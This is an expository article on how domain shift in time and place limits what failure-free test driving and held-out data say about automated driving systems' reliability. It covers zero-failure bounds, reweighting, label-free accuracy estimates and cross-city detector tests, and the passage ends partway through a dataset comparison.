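# Domain shift in time and place and the reliability of driving systems measured on test data

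## What a test drive measures

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steer and brake a car, monitor the road and choose manoeuvres without a human driver. Developers measure its failure rate largely by driving it and counting the failures. They collect this count on certain streets in certain months, but usually want to draw conclusions about other streets and later months as well.

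Suppose a developer drives its cars for a year in a dry city, covers 3 million kilometres without a failure, and now wants to release them in a rainy one. The record is strong evidence of reliability on dry roads, because a system that failed more often than about once in a million kilometres would probably have failed at least once during the year. The evidence for wet roads is weaker. If rain fell during 1% of the driving, the cars covered only 30,000 wet kilometres, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above about one per 10,000 kilometres, a hundred times the rate for the full distance. If it never rained, the record rules out no failure rate in rain. Part of the evidence may still carry over, since the rainy city also has dry afternoons. Engineers may also have good reasons to think that a car that brakes for cyclists on dry asphalt will detect them through drizzle, but those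 reasons come from knowledge of the sensors and software rather than from the kilometre count.

Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent, had a similar problem in 2026. In May it suspended service in six US cities after its driverless cars drove onto flooded roads, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026); one car in Atlanta stopped in water almost up to its headlights. In November it paused its Bay Area service during a storm, and one of its cars blocked a flooded San Francisco intersection, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) cites over 100 million fully autonomous miles and lists rain among the conditions that the system handles. Neither news report gives the distance that the cars drove through floods, so we can't calculate a failure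 rate from them. But they show that a system with a very large total mileage can still perform poorly in a condition that presumably makes up very little of it.

### Terms

A failure rate is the probability of a defined failure per kilometre, hour, camera frame or trip. Both the failure and the unit must be defined in advance. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, uses "failure" only for intended behaviour that ends because of a fault, and treats a missed detection by fault-free equipment separately, as a matter of operational safety. A failure rate for driving has to cover both, since a pedestrian the camera misses is in as much danger whether or not the camera is broken. A missed detection also has to be defined numerically. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance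 for machine learning*, gives the example of a pedestrian detector that must find each person within a critical range in any sequence of N images. Changing the range or N changes the failure rate for the same car.

The unit of measurement matters just as much. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) discuss an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, and accept rates per kilometre or per trip as alternatives. At an average of 50 km/h, the hourly rate equals one death in 500 million kilometres. A city shuttle averaging 25 km/h can meet the same hourly criterion with one death in 250 million kilometres, which is twice the death rate per kilometre.

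Held-out test data are recordings that developers keep out of training and use only to measure performance. A developer might record 1,000 drives, train a pedestrian detector on 800 of them and count its misses on the other 200. All frames from a drive should go in the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a detector could do well on a test frame just because it had memorised a neighbouring one. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, make what they call an ad hoc assumption that frames less than a metre apart are highly correlated and that little correlation remains after ten metres.

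A condition is a class of driving situations, such as snow at night, within which one treats the failure rate as constant. How narrowly to define each class is a judgement. Waymo describes snow as a spectrum from a light dusting to a complete whiteout, over roads that may be snow-covered or icy in patches. The failure rate varies within a single class that covers all of this, but splitting it into twenty classes leaves few test kilometres in each.

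The operational profile is the share of driving that falls in each condition. Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year and Nashville under five, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, so the same car with the same software would meet a different profile in each city. Its overall failure rate could differ too, because that rate is the average of the failure rates in each condition, weighted by those shares. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) mentions in passing that autonomous vehicles need such probabilities, "not merely a list of possible scenarios". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the idea in a method for image classifiers. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how robust the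 classifier is in each, and weight the cells by the profile to get a probability of misclassification per input.

The profile also separates measuring a failure rate from looking for faults. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that testing that ignores the profile may use its budget on failures that almost never occur in use. A day of provoked skids on a test track can show engineers where a system breaks, but it can't give them a failure rate for a city, because nobody knows how many ordinary kilometres each skid represents.

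The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times for which the developer designed the system. The Commission's definition names environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. Waymo, for example, maps its Northern California area in two tones, with the lighter one showing the extension that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. The ODD specifies whether driving in snow is included, and the operational profile gives the share of driving that takes place in snow. If snow is excluded, the car still has to detect the first flakes and stop safely, and it can fail to do so. EU rules require a minimal risk manoeuvre, in effect a controlled stop, when the car reaches the boundary of its ODD.

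Domain shift is any difference between the distribution of situations in testing and the distribution in deployment. Examples include moving from the dry city to the rainy one, testing in summer before a winter launch, and adding a tram line to streets where the cars have already been tested. These shifts can all occur within the car's ODD, since a developer can write "rain" into the ODD and test almost entirely in sunshine. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes how such a mismatch exposes neural networks in general to inputs that were absent from testing and leads to unexpected failures.

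### Overfitting and sampling error

A model overfits when it memorises its training data and does worse on new data. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in its training images and 1 in 50 in held-out images from the same streets. The gap is overfitting, and the developer can detect it before release and change the training, because the held-out images give a sound estimate of the miss rate on those streets. An average may still hide part of the problem because, as Burton notes, a model can overfit in some parts of an ODD and learn too crude a rule in others.

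Sampling error depends on how much data the test includes. If the developer had tested on only 100 pedestrians and counted 2 misses, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate on those streets would run from about 0.2% to 7%. Testing on more pedestrians from the same streets would narrow that interval.

More data from the same conditions do not fix domain shift. A million dry-weather pedestrians can show that the miss rate in dry weather is very close to 2% while the rate in rain is 8%. Another million will narrow the interval around 2% without moving it closer to 8%. Held-out data from the dry city cannot reveal the difference either, because they lack rain just as the training data do. In Burton's worked table for a pedestrian detector, the row for false alarms due to distributional shift (his name for domain shift) lists no remedy at design time. The only entry is a safeguard during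 driving, software that flags unfamiliar inputs.

### The zero-failure bound

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. Let p be the probability of a failure in any one kilometre, and let the outcome of each kilometre be independent of the others. One kilometre passes cleanly with probability 1 − p, and n kilometres in a row pass cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean run would have had a chance of only 5%:

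(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

and since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small,

p ≈ 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n.

For the 3 million clean kilometres in the dry city, p is about 1 in a million per kilometre. A system with that failure rate would complete the whole test without a failure one time in twenty. A system ten times safer would do so about three times in four, so the clean run mainly rules out bad systems and is poor evidence for choosing between a good one and an excellent one. If the failure in question is a fatal crash, 1 in a million is a modest result, because Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that human drivers in Germany cover at least 250 million kilometres per death.

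Changing the confidence level changes only the constant. Gottschalk and colleagues, who derive the bound as a special case of an exact binomial test, put the factor at about 3 for 95% confidence and 9.2 for 99.99%. The textbook case comes from software that must act on demand, such as software that shuts down a reactor. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) cites a system that survives 4,602 demands without failure, which supports a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 per demand at 99% confidence. The equation above gives 4,603 demands when 0.01 replaces 0.05 and p is 0.001.

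### The same-distribution premise

Bishop and colleagues make two assumptions in their example. Whoever judges the outcomes must recognise every failure and raise no false alarms, and each test case must be as likely to be selected as it is in real use. For driving, the second assumption means that the test situations and the deployment situations come from the same distribution. The p in the equation is the failure rate under the test distribution. Treating it as the failure rate in the rainy city requires assuming that the two distributions match, which failure-free driving in the dry city cannot establish, however many kilometres it covers.

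Engineers can sometimes come close to testing a system under conditions representative of its use. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, experts could not agree that the main protection system's software met its original target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. Regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, and statistically representative testing later supported that figure at high confidence, as Bishop and colleagues recount. Such testing is presumably easier for a reactor's protection system because it faces far fewer kinds of demand than a car in a city.

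Any remaining doubt about the premise lowers confidence in the claim, and Bishop and colleagues warn that the size of the reduction is hard to calculate and will probably need expert judgement. Suppose an assessor thinks it 80% likely that the rainy city resembles the dry one closely enough, and has no idea of the failure rate if it does not. The assessor can then have at least 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, confidence in the 1-in-a-million claim. A further 30 million dry kilometres would push the 0.95 towards 1, but could not raise this lower bound above 80%.

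Burton argues that nobody can completely measure the deployment distribution, so a developer cannot rely on direct measurement to escape the premise. He states the safety requirement with a function that assigns a probability to every possible input in the ODD. Among the inputs that meet the system's stated assumptions, those that it handles correctly must carry at least a set share of the probability. He writes that for a task as complex as driving, this function "can never be perfectly characterized". In practice, developers divide the number of failures in the test by the number of test inputs, which treats every input as equally likely. The result depends on how often the test included what Burton calls triggering conditions, the inputs that expose a weakness in the model. He therefore regards any measured failure rate as an approximation of the rate in operation.

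The arithmetic of rare events supports him. The zero-failure bound applies to sightings as well as to failures. If a fleet drives 3 million kilometres without encountering an overturned lorry across its lane, we can conclude only that such encounters happen less than about once per million kilometres. If the car mishandles every one of them, they could raise its failure rate by as much as one per million kilometres, and there may be thousands of other situations that the fleet has not encountered. Nobody has thought to list some of these, and others are known but their frequency is hard to estimate, like the snowfall in New Orleans that Waymo calls a once-in-100-year event.

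Measured failure rates are still useful. The shares of common conditions are easy to find, since weather services record hours of rain and cities count traffic. The shares of rare situations are the unknown ones, and these situations hardly affect a failure rate of 1 in 100 but may determine a rate of 1 in a million. Burton therefore combines direct measurement with other evidence, including analysis of where the model is weak and safeguards that act while the car drives.

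### Redundant subsystems

Many designs give the same safety task to two or more subsystems, such as one that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar (laser ranging). The car then fails to detect a pedestrian only if all of them fail in the same situation. If the subsystems fail independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, so developers can test each one separately on far less data than they would need to test the whole system.

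Gottschalk and colleagues questioned, in a single sentence, whether testing even weakly correlated subsystems is viable "in the presence of domain shifts in time and location". This raises two questions. The first is whether a failure rate measured on one set of roads, dates and road users holds for another. The second is whether two subsystems that failed independently of each other in a dry city will still do so in the rain.

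## How a failure rate changes when conditions change

To see how a change of conditions affects the overall failure rate, let p₁ be the share of kilometres in condition 1 and q₁ the probability of a failure per kilometre there, and so on for all m conditions. The weighted average per kilometre is then

Q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₘqₘ

Suppose a car fails once per million kilometres on clear roads and once per 10,000 kilometres in snow. In a city where 0.1% of the driving is in snow, it fails about 1.1 times per million kilometres. In a city where 10% is in snow, it fails 10.9 times per million kilometres, although it handles each kind of road as well as in the first city.

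### Three kinds of shift

In that example, only the share of driving in each condition changed. The test results remain useful after such a shift because the failure rate in each condition is the same in both cities, so the developer only has to weight the rates differently.

The failure rate within a condition can also change while the share of driving in each condition stays the same. Most US cities let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City generally forbids it. A camera could record the same red light and empty junction in New York as in a city that allows the turn, but turning would generally be a mistake only in New York. Local habits are harder to program than traffic rules. For example, a pedestrian standing at the kerb facing the road may be more likely to step out in one city than in another.

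The new city may also contain a condition that the test never included, such as streets with tram tracks. If 1% of the driving there is on such streets, they add 0.01 × q to the overall failure rate, where q is the failure rate on those streets. The test gives no information about q. If q were one failure per 1,000 kilometres, tram streets would add 10 failures per million kilometres to the overall rate, ten times the rate on clear roads.

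How finely an assessor divides the driving partly determines whether a change counts as a change in the shares of conditions or a change within one condition. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, brightened the images from a simple driving simulator and measured how far a neural network's steering strayed from the correct angle. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the steering was barely usable after an increase of 80 and no longer worked properly after an increase of 120. An assessor who files all these images under "daylight" will find a higher failure rate within daylight in a sunnier city. One who separates glare from ordinary daylight may instead find that the failure rate in each is unchanged and that glare makes up a larger share of the driving.

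Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Available Guardrails* how much more data finer classes need when classifiers answer only when they seem reliable. If 5% of a classifier's answers are wrong, an assessor needs 179 test answers for an 80% chance of certifying, at 95% confidence, that at least 90% of its answers are right. Giving the same guarantee for fifty groups at once takes 450 answers per group, or 22,500 in all.

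### A bound for a different profile

A test without failures gives a developer only upper bounds on the failure rates. Suppose that snow fell during 0.1% of the 3 million failure-free kilometres. The zero-failure bound for the whole distance is still 1 failure per million kilometres, but only 3,000 of those kilometres were driven in snow, and they rule out only snow failure rates above 1 per 1,000 kilometres. In a city where 10% of driving is in snow, a car with that snow failure rate would fail once per 10,000 kilometres overall. The bound for the city is therefore a hundred times higher than the one from the test, because snow's share of the driving is a hundred times larger.

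If the test contained no snow, it sets no upper bound on the failure rate in snow. A car that failed on every snowy kilometre would have passed the same test, and in the new city it would fail once every ten kilometres.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out the general formula for a system whose test profile differs from its profile in use. They had nuclear protection systems in mind. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, include in their definition of statistical testing the requirement that test cases be as probable as in actual use. Bishop and Povyakalo drop this requirement but keep the other usual assumptions that the test runs are independent, that every failure would be noticed, and that no failure occurs. They also assume that every demand falls into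 exactly one class, that the assessor knows each class's share of demands in use, and that the failure probability within each class is the same in the test and in use.

We can derive their formula by counting expected failures. If the test includes n₁ kilometres in condition 1, the expected number of failures there is n₁q₁. A clean run over all conditions has a probability of about

e^−(n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₘqₘ)

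and this stays above 5% as long as the expected number of failures in the whole test is below ln 20, or about 3. Any combination of rates that meets this limit is compatible with the clean test. The bound comes from the combination that does most harm in the new city.

In the snow example, one expected failure in snow corresponds to a snow rate of 1 in 3,000, which adds 0.1/3,000, or about 33 failures per million kilometres, to the rate in the new city. One expected failure on clear roads adds only 0.9/2,997,000, or 0.3 per million. The worst case therefore assigns all three expected failures to snow and none to clear roads, which gives 100 per million kilometres, or 1 in 10,000. In general,

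Q ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

where pᵢ is the share of condition i in deployment, nᵢ is the number of clean tests in it, and 1 − α is the confidence level. The worst condition needs at least three tests at 95% confidence, or five at 99%. With fewer, the formula still gives an upper bound, but a needlessly high one. For systems that run continuously, Bishop and Povyakalo replace the number of tests with hours of failure-free running, and kilometres can take the place of hours.

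One numerical example has 3,000 tests without a failure, divided into five classes. When each class has the same share of use as of testing, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 failure per 1,000 demands. In the second case, ten percentage points of use move from class 5 to class 3, which has only six tests.

| Class | Clean tests | Share in test | Share in use | Share in use ÷ tests |
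|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 0.0170 |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0.0003 |

Multiplying the largest ratio, 0.017, by ln 20 gives a bound of about 0.051, or 1 failure in 20 demands. That is 51 times the original bound, just as the share of class 3 is 51 times its share in the test. An exact numerical solution gives 0.040, so the formula is conservative, overstating the bound by about 27%.

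Bishop and Povyakalo also express the loss as a reduction in the number of relevant tests. For the snowy city, only 30,000 of the 3 million kilometres are relevant: all 3,000 driven in snow, plus 27,000 on clear roads to match the city's mix of conditions. The other 2.97 million do not lower the bound.

Extra tests in the neglected class are therefore very effective. In the five-class example, 300 more tests in class 3 limit the increase in the bound to a factor of 2.3, whichever class gains the ten percentage points. Adding 300 tests to every class restores the original bound. For the fleet, another 297,000 failure-free kilometres in snow would bring the snow total to 300,000 and the bound for the new city back to 1 in a million. That is only a tenth more driving if all of it is in snow, but at home the fleet would have to cover almost 300 million kilometres to drive that far in snow.

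The formula is sensitive to errors in the shares of rare conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that the bound could grow a hundredfold if an assessor puts a scenario's share at 1 in a million when it could be as high as 1 in 10,000. An assessor who knows almost nothing about the new profile needs far more tests. If there are fifty conditions and the assessor knows only that none makes up more than 10% of the driving, each condition needs 300,000 failure-free kilometres to support a bound of 1 in a million, for a total of 15 million kilometres.

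Two of the assumptions are harder to meet on a road than in a reactor. A reactor's protection system normally resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state and the runs are independent. A fleet's 3,000 snowy kilometres may all come from two storms on the same streets, which would make them poor evidence about deeper snow or steeper hills. The formula also assumes that the failure rate in snow is the same in both cities, and corrects only for a change in the share of driving done in each condition.

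### Reweighting the test results

When a test has produced some failures, the developer can estimate the failure rate under new conditions as well as bound it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual method, importance weighting, which uses recordings labelled with the right answer. The method weights each result by the frequency of that kind of input in deployment divided by its frequency in the test.

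In the snow example, each snowy kilometre has a weight of 100 and each clear one a weight of about 0.9. Suppose the fleet had failed three times in snow and three times on clear roads. The raw failure rate is 2 per million kilometres, and the reweighted rate for the snowy city is about 101 per million:

0.1 × 3/3,000 + 0.9 × 3/2,997,000 ≈ 0.000101

Nearly all of this estimate depends on three events. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 290 per million kilometres. Large weights magnify random error whenever the test contains few examples of a condition that is common in deployment. If the test records no failures in snow, the estimated snow rate is zero whatever the weight, and the developer has to use the bound instead. Reweighting cannot account for snow at all if the test included none.

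Weights are also hard to calculate for something as complex as a camera image, because nobody can say how often a particular image will occur. Developers can avoid this by grouping the data by a few broad conditions, such as weather and time of day, and weighting each group. The groups then have to capture whatever affects the failure rate. If wet snow blinds a sensor and dry snow doesn't, using a single "snow" group will underestimate the failure rate in a city with wetter snow than the test data.

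A developer who doesn't know the new shares can sometimes estimate them from unlabelled recordings. Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, start with a classifier's predictions and revise the estimated share of each class after every new sample. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, the method outperformed the best existing methods of one common type. It assumes that each class looks the same as before, so a developer could use it to estimate how much more common cyclists are in a new city if they look like the cyclists in the test.

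### What unlabelled recordings leave open

Any car with cameras can record a new city, but labelling the recordings by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a model's accuracy in a new domain from unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no such method works for every kind of shift. To determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy from labelled data in the old domain and unlabelled data in the new one, researchers must also make an assumption that fixes how likely each answer is to be right for each input in the new domain.

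Suppose a crude pedestrian detector raises an alarm whenever an image patch contains an upright shape. In the test city, half of the patches contain a pedestrian. Upright shapes appear in 90% of the patches with a pedestrian and in 30% of the others, because of posts and signs. The detector therefore misclassifies 20% of all patches. In unlabelled recordings from the new city, upright shapes appear in 42% of the patches, compared with 60% in the test city.

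Perhaps there are fewer pedestrians. If people and posts look the same as before, the figure of 42% implies that 20% of the patches contain a pedestrian. The detector misses 10% of those and raises false alarms on 30% of the rest, so its error rate rises to 26%. Statisticians call it label shift when the shares of the classes change but the appearance of each class doesn't.

Perhaps instead upright shapes become less common, appearing in only 42% of patches, but each still has a 75% chance of being a pedestrian, and a patch without one still has a 12.5% chance of containing a pedestrian. The error rate is then 0.42 × 25% + 0.58 × 12.5%, or about 18%, which is lower than in the test city. In this kind of change, called covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes but the probability of each answer given the input doesn't.

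The recordings fit both explanations. A million more would make the 42% more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between 18% and 26%. The two assumptions could also both be false. If every upright shape in the new city were a mannequin outside a shop, the detector would err on at least 42% of the patches, and the share of upright shapes would look the same. Garg and colleagues use two bell curves to make this argument, and show that a method that gives the right error rate under covariate shift must give the wrong one under label shift, and vice versa.

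Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that anyone who relies on a method because it worked in experiments on past shifts implicitly assumes that the same unstated condition will hold for the next one. Real shifts might well share enough structure to make this assumption useful, but this has to be tested, and the results so far are mixed.

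### Estimates from confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average these scores, so an average of 93% in a new city gives an estimated error rate of 7%. This method fails when a model gives high scores to wrong answers, which is common on unfamiliar data.

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, doesn't require the confidence scores to equal the true probabilities. The developer first measures the error rate on held-out data from the test city, say 2%, and sets a confidence threshold that 2% of those images fall below. If 8% of the images from the new city fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate there is 8%. For this estimate to be accurate, the same threshold has to work in both cities.

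The method's estimates are often close to correct. With one standard network, they were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on a newly collected set of ordinary photographs and 2.7 points on satellite images. Importance weighting with the model's confidence as its only slice was off by 6.5 points on the ordinary photographs.

The errors were larger when the new data contained kinds of object that were missing from training. On a benchmark of living things, the average error was 4.2 points when the new images showed the same subgroups of each class and 11.4 points when they showed different ones. On a benchmark of inanimate objects, it rose from 10.3 to 18.3 points. A similar case would be a network that learned "vehicle" from cars and lorries and was then shown rickshaws. Reweighting also fails in a similar situation, when the new conditions include one that the test never covered.

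Garg and colleagues also identify a shift that makes their method overestimate accuracy. In a simple mathematical model, one feature reliably separates two classes, while a misleading feature happens to accompany the right answer. The method's estimates stay accurate when the misleading feature becomes more or less common, but they are too high when the range of the reliable feature shrinks. A developer cannot tell from unlabelled recordings which of these changes has happened.

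### Estimates from agreement

Another approach compares the answers of several models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied hundreds of neural networks in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, a paper partly motivated by self-driving cars in new cities and changing weather. For each pair of networks, they measured how often the two gave the same answer on familiar data and on shifted data, which requires no labels. On many datasets, when they plotted the pairs' agreement rates on shifted data against those on familiar data, the points lay close to a straight line. The accuracies of the individual networks, plotted the same way, lay on almost the same line.

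A developer can use this to translate a known accuracy into an unknown one. The line is straight only after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

For small photographs with artificial fog, the line fitted to the agreement rates has slope a = 0.870 and intercept b = −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear images has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so its predicted accuracy in fog is Φ(0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239) = Φ(1.19), or about 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies, which requires labels, gives 87.4%. Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 percentage points on the datasets where the pattern holds.

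The pattern held on six of the eight shifts in the main results, including artificial fog and snow. It failed on tissue images from different hospitals, where the line explained only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy, and was weak on photographs from wildlife cameras. In those two cases, agreement between the networks was also far from a straight line, which would have warned the developer. A developer using the confidence threshold would get no such warning. But the warning depends on an observed link between agreement and accuracy, and nobody has proved that this link holds for every shift.

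Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. If they all learned from the same clear-weather images, they may all miss a pedestrian in a white coat against snow, and that frame counts as agreement. The method works only if the mistakes all the models share increase in proportion to the mistakes only some of them make.

### A bound from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg tried to find an upper bound on the error rather than a best estimate. They start from the identity that a classifier's error rate in the new domain equals its error rate in the old domain plus the change in how often it disagrees with the correct labels. Those labels are unknown in the new domain, so they train a second classifier, called a critic, to stand in for them. The critic learns to agree with the original classifier on images from the old domain and to disagree with it on as many images from the new domain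 as possible.

Suppose a detector has an error rate of 2% in the test city, and it is compared with critics of a fairly simple type. If the critic whose disagreement with the detector rises most between cities disagrees on 1% of the old images and 12% of the new ones, the gap is 11 points. The bound on the detector's error rate in the new city is then 13%, plus a margin for sampling error. The bound is low if no critic can disagree much in the new city while still matching the detector in the old one. The bound assumes that the detector's disagreement with the correct labels rises by no more than its disagreement with the critic.

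Rosenfeld and Garg compared the bound with earlier methods on eleven image datasets. For networks with ordinary training, the version they recommend was a valid upper bound in 99% of the shifts, but it was off by 15 percentage points on average. A more cautious version was always valid but was off by 28 points. The confidence threshold was off by 6.7 points on average, but its estimate was at or above the true error in only 30% of the shifts. In the other 70%, it underestimated the error by 8.4 points on average. They also found that earlier methods tended to be most optimistic where the true accuracy was lowest.

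The assumption is most likely to fail for networks trained to ignore the difference between two domains, such as two cities. This training makes the network's representations of the two cities more alike, which makes it hard for the critic to disagree with the network, even if the network still makes many mistakes in the new city. For these networks, the share of valid bounds fell from 99% to 75%. This is a problem for driving because developers who are worried about a new city have good reason to train their networks this way.

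Finding the critic that disagrees most with the model is also difficult, and a weak search underestimates the gap. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that the resulting error bound looks better because it is tighter, but may be lower than the true error. The paper proposes a different training objective meant to find larger gaps.

### Label-free estimates for driving

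Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that choose one label per image. A driving system has to locate several objects at once, and researchers have only begun to adapt the methods to that task. *LanePerf* (2025) describes label-free evaluation of lane detection as an open and underexplored challenge, partly because an image can contain anywhere from zero to many lanes.

*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for object detectors that alters each image in several ways and measures how much the detector's boxes overlap between the altered copies. On datasets that include street scenes, the score had over 90% congruence with measures that require labels. It can help to compare two detectors or pick out difficult scenes, but it isn't a failure rate, because a detector that mistakes a life-size photograph on the side of a bus for a pedestrian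 in every copy still gets a high score.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two ways to estimate a radar detector's error rate without labeled data. One uses the detector's average confidence, and the other uses the mix of classes in the training data as its reference. Most of the second method's estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of the detector's predictions.

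Errors of this size make the methods unsuitable as evidence for very low failure rates. Two percentage points are 20,000 failures per million images, whereas the developer in the snow example wants to distinguish 1 failure per million kilometres from 100. The units differ, and a missed pedestrian in one frame rarely causes a crash, but the gap is too large for these differences to matter. Even with a perfect critic, Rosenfeld and Garg's formula includes a sampling margin of about √(11.5/n) for n images from each city at 99% confidence. That is 3.4 percentage points for 10,000 images from each city, and reducing it to one in a million would take more than 11 trillion images from each. Label-free estimates can show that a detector has probably become much worse in a new city, which is a good reason to delay a launch, but they can't show that the detector is safe enough to launch.

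### Certificates under shift

Priye and colleagues tested how a shift affects a statistical guarantee for selective predictors, which answer only when their confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstain, for example by passing the case to a person. The precision of such a system is the share of its answers that are right, and its coverage is the share of all cases it answers. A certificate guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that precision is at least a target value, here 90%. Most of the experiments on shift used a language dataset of user requests, which a model sorts by purpose. Some of the requests fit none of the categories the model knows.

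The researchers increased the share of out-of-scope requests from about 6% in their evaluation data to 30%. With the old threshold, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the data with the exact new shares raised precision to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%, so the system abstained on more than half of all requests. When the researchers had to estimate the shares, coverage was higher, at 68.7%, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

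In another experiment, the inputs stayed the same but some confident correct answers were turned into errors. Reweighting can't help here because every kind of input is as common as before, so every weight is 1 and the result doesn't change. Reweighting would also fail for a city with identical streets where pedestrians at the kerb step out more often. The change would show only in the outcomes, because the recordings up to the moment of the step would look the same.

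Fresh labels from the new distribution do reveal the change. When the shift was at 5% severity, recalibrating on new labels brought precision to 91.3%, but coverage fell to 51.7%. At 10% severity, the system could no longer certify any threshold and abstained on everything. Abstaining is an inconvenience in a chatbot, but a car in moving traffic must still do something, such as slow down or stop, which carries its own risk.

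Monitoring was too slow to replace recalibration. The researchers labelled 5% of the traffic and checked it at regular intervals, but they detected a shift of 2.5% within 2,000 labelled checks only about 11% of the time. In the meantime, the system would have kept answering under an invalid certificate.

### Fresh labels

Testing on a random sample of labelled cases from the new domain requires no assumption about how that domain differs from the old one. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, used this approach for electricity grids. Grid operators need to know whether the failure of any single line would overload another. A full calculation for every line takes too long, so they use a quick approximation to decide which lines to skip. Manoharan set a limit of 15% on the share of skipped cases that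 would cause an overload. Under heavier load, this share rose to between 50% and 86% on two of three test grids when the thresholds were based on old data.

Adjusting the threshold in response to new outcomes didn't solve the problem. On one grid, every case in one group caused an overload, but the quick approximation showed none for 97% of them, so no threshold could separate those cases from the safe ones. Reweighting would have required the ratio between the new and old distributions, which nobody knew. Manoharan's method runs the full calculation on a small random sample of current cases each time and sets the threshold from the results. It kept all three grids within the limit and avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. A poor approximation means the method must run more full calculations, but the guarantee still holds.

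Grid operators can compute the right answer for any case they choose. To find out whether a car would have hit someone, a developer of driving systems must drive, simulate or ask a person to judge. The grid's limit on the rate of violations is also much looser. At 95% confidence, 19 random checks without a violation support a limit of 15%, while a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million such checks. The sample describes only the period it comes from, so Manoharan draws a new one for each decision.

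Applied strictly, this approach requires another 3 million failure-free kilometres in the snowy city, as many as in the original test. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula requires only 297,000 more, all in snow. The developer avoids the other 2.7 million kilometres by assuming that clear roads are as safe in the new city as in the old one and that snow is the same everywhere.

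## New places and different road users

Researchers check whether performance carries over from one city to another by training a model on recordings from one place and testing it in another. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the score, and its cause is often more specific than the change of place.

### Car detectors in another country

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained a car detector on each of five public datasets and tested each detector on all five. Using only lidar, the detectors had to draw a three-dimensional box around every car. KITTI contains daytime, clear-weather scenes from the area around Karlsruhe. Argoverse comes from Miami and Pittsburgh, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, Lyft's dataset from Palo Alto, and Waymo's from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco.

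A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover, exceeded 0.7. Average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, combines the share of cars the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. The researchers calculated it for the full boxes and for their outlines seen from above.

For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, a detector trained on Waymo's data had an average precision of 85.3 when tested on Waymo's data and 13.1 when tested on recordings from around Karlsruhe, Germany. A detector trained on the Karlsruhe data scored 82.5 on Karlsruhe data and 11.9 on Waymo's.

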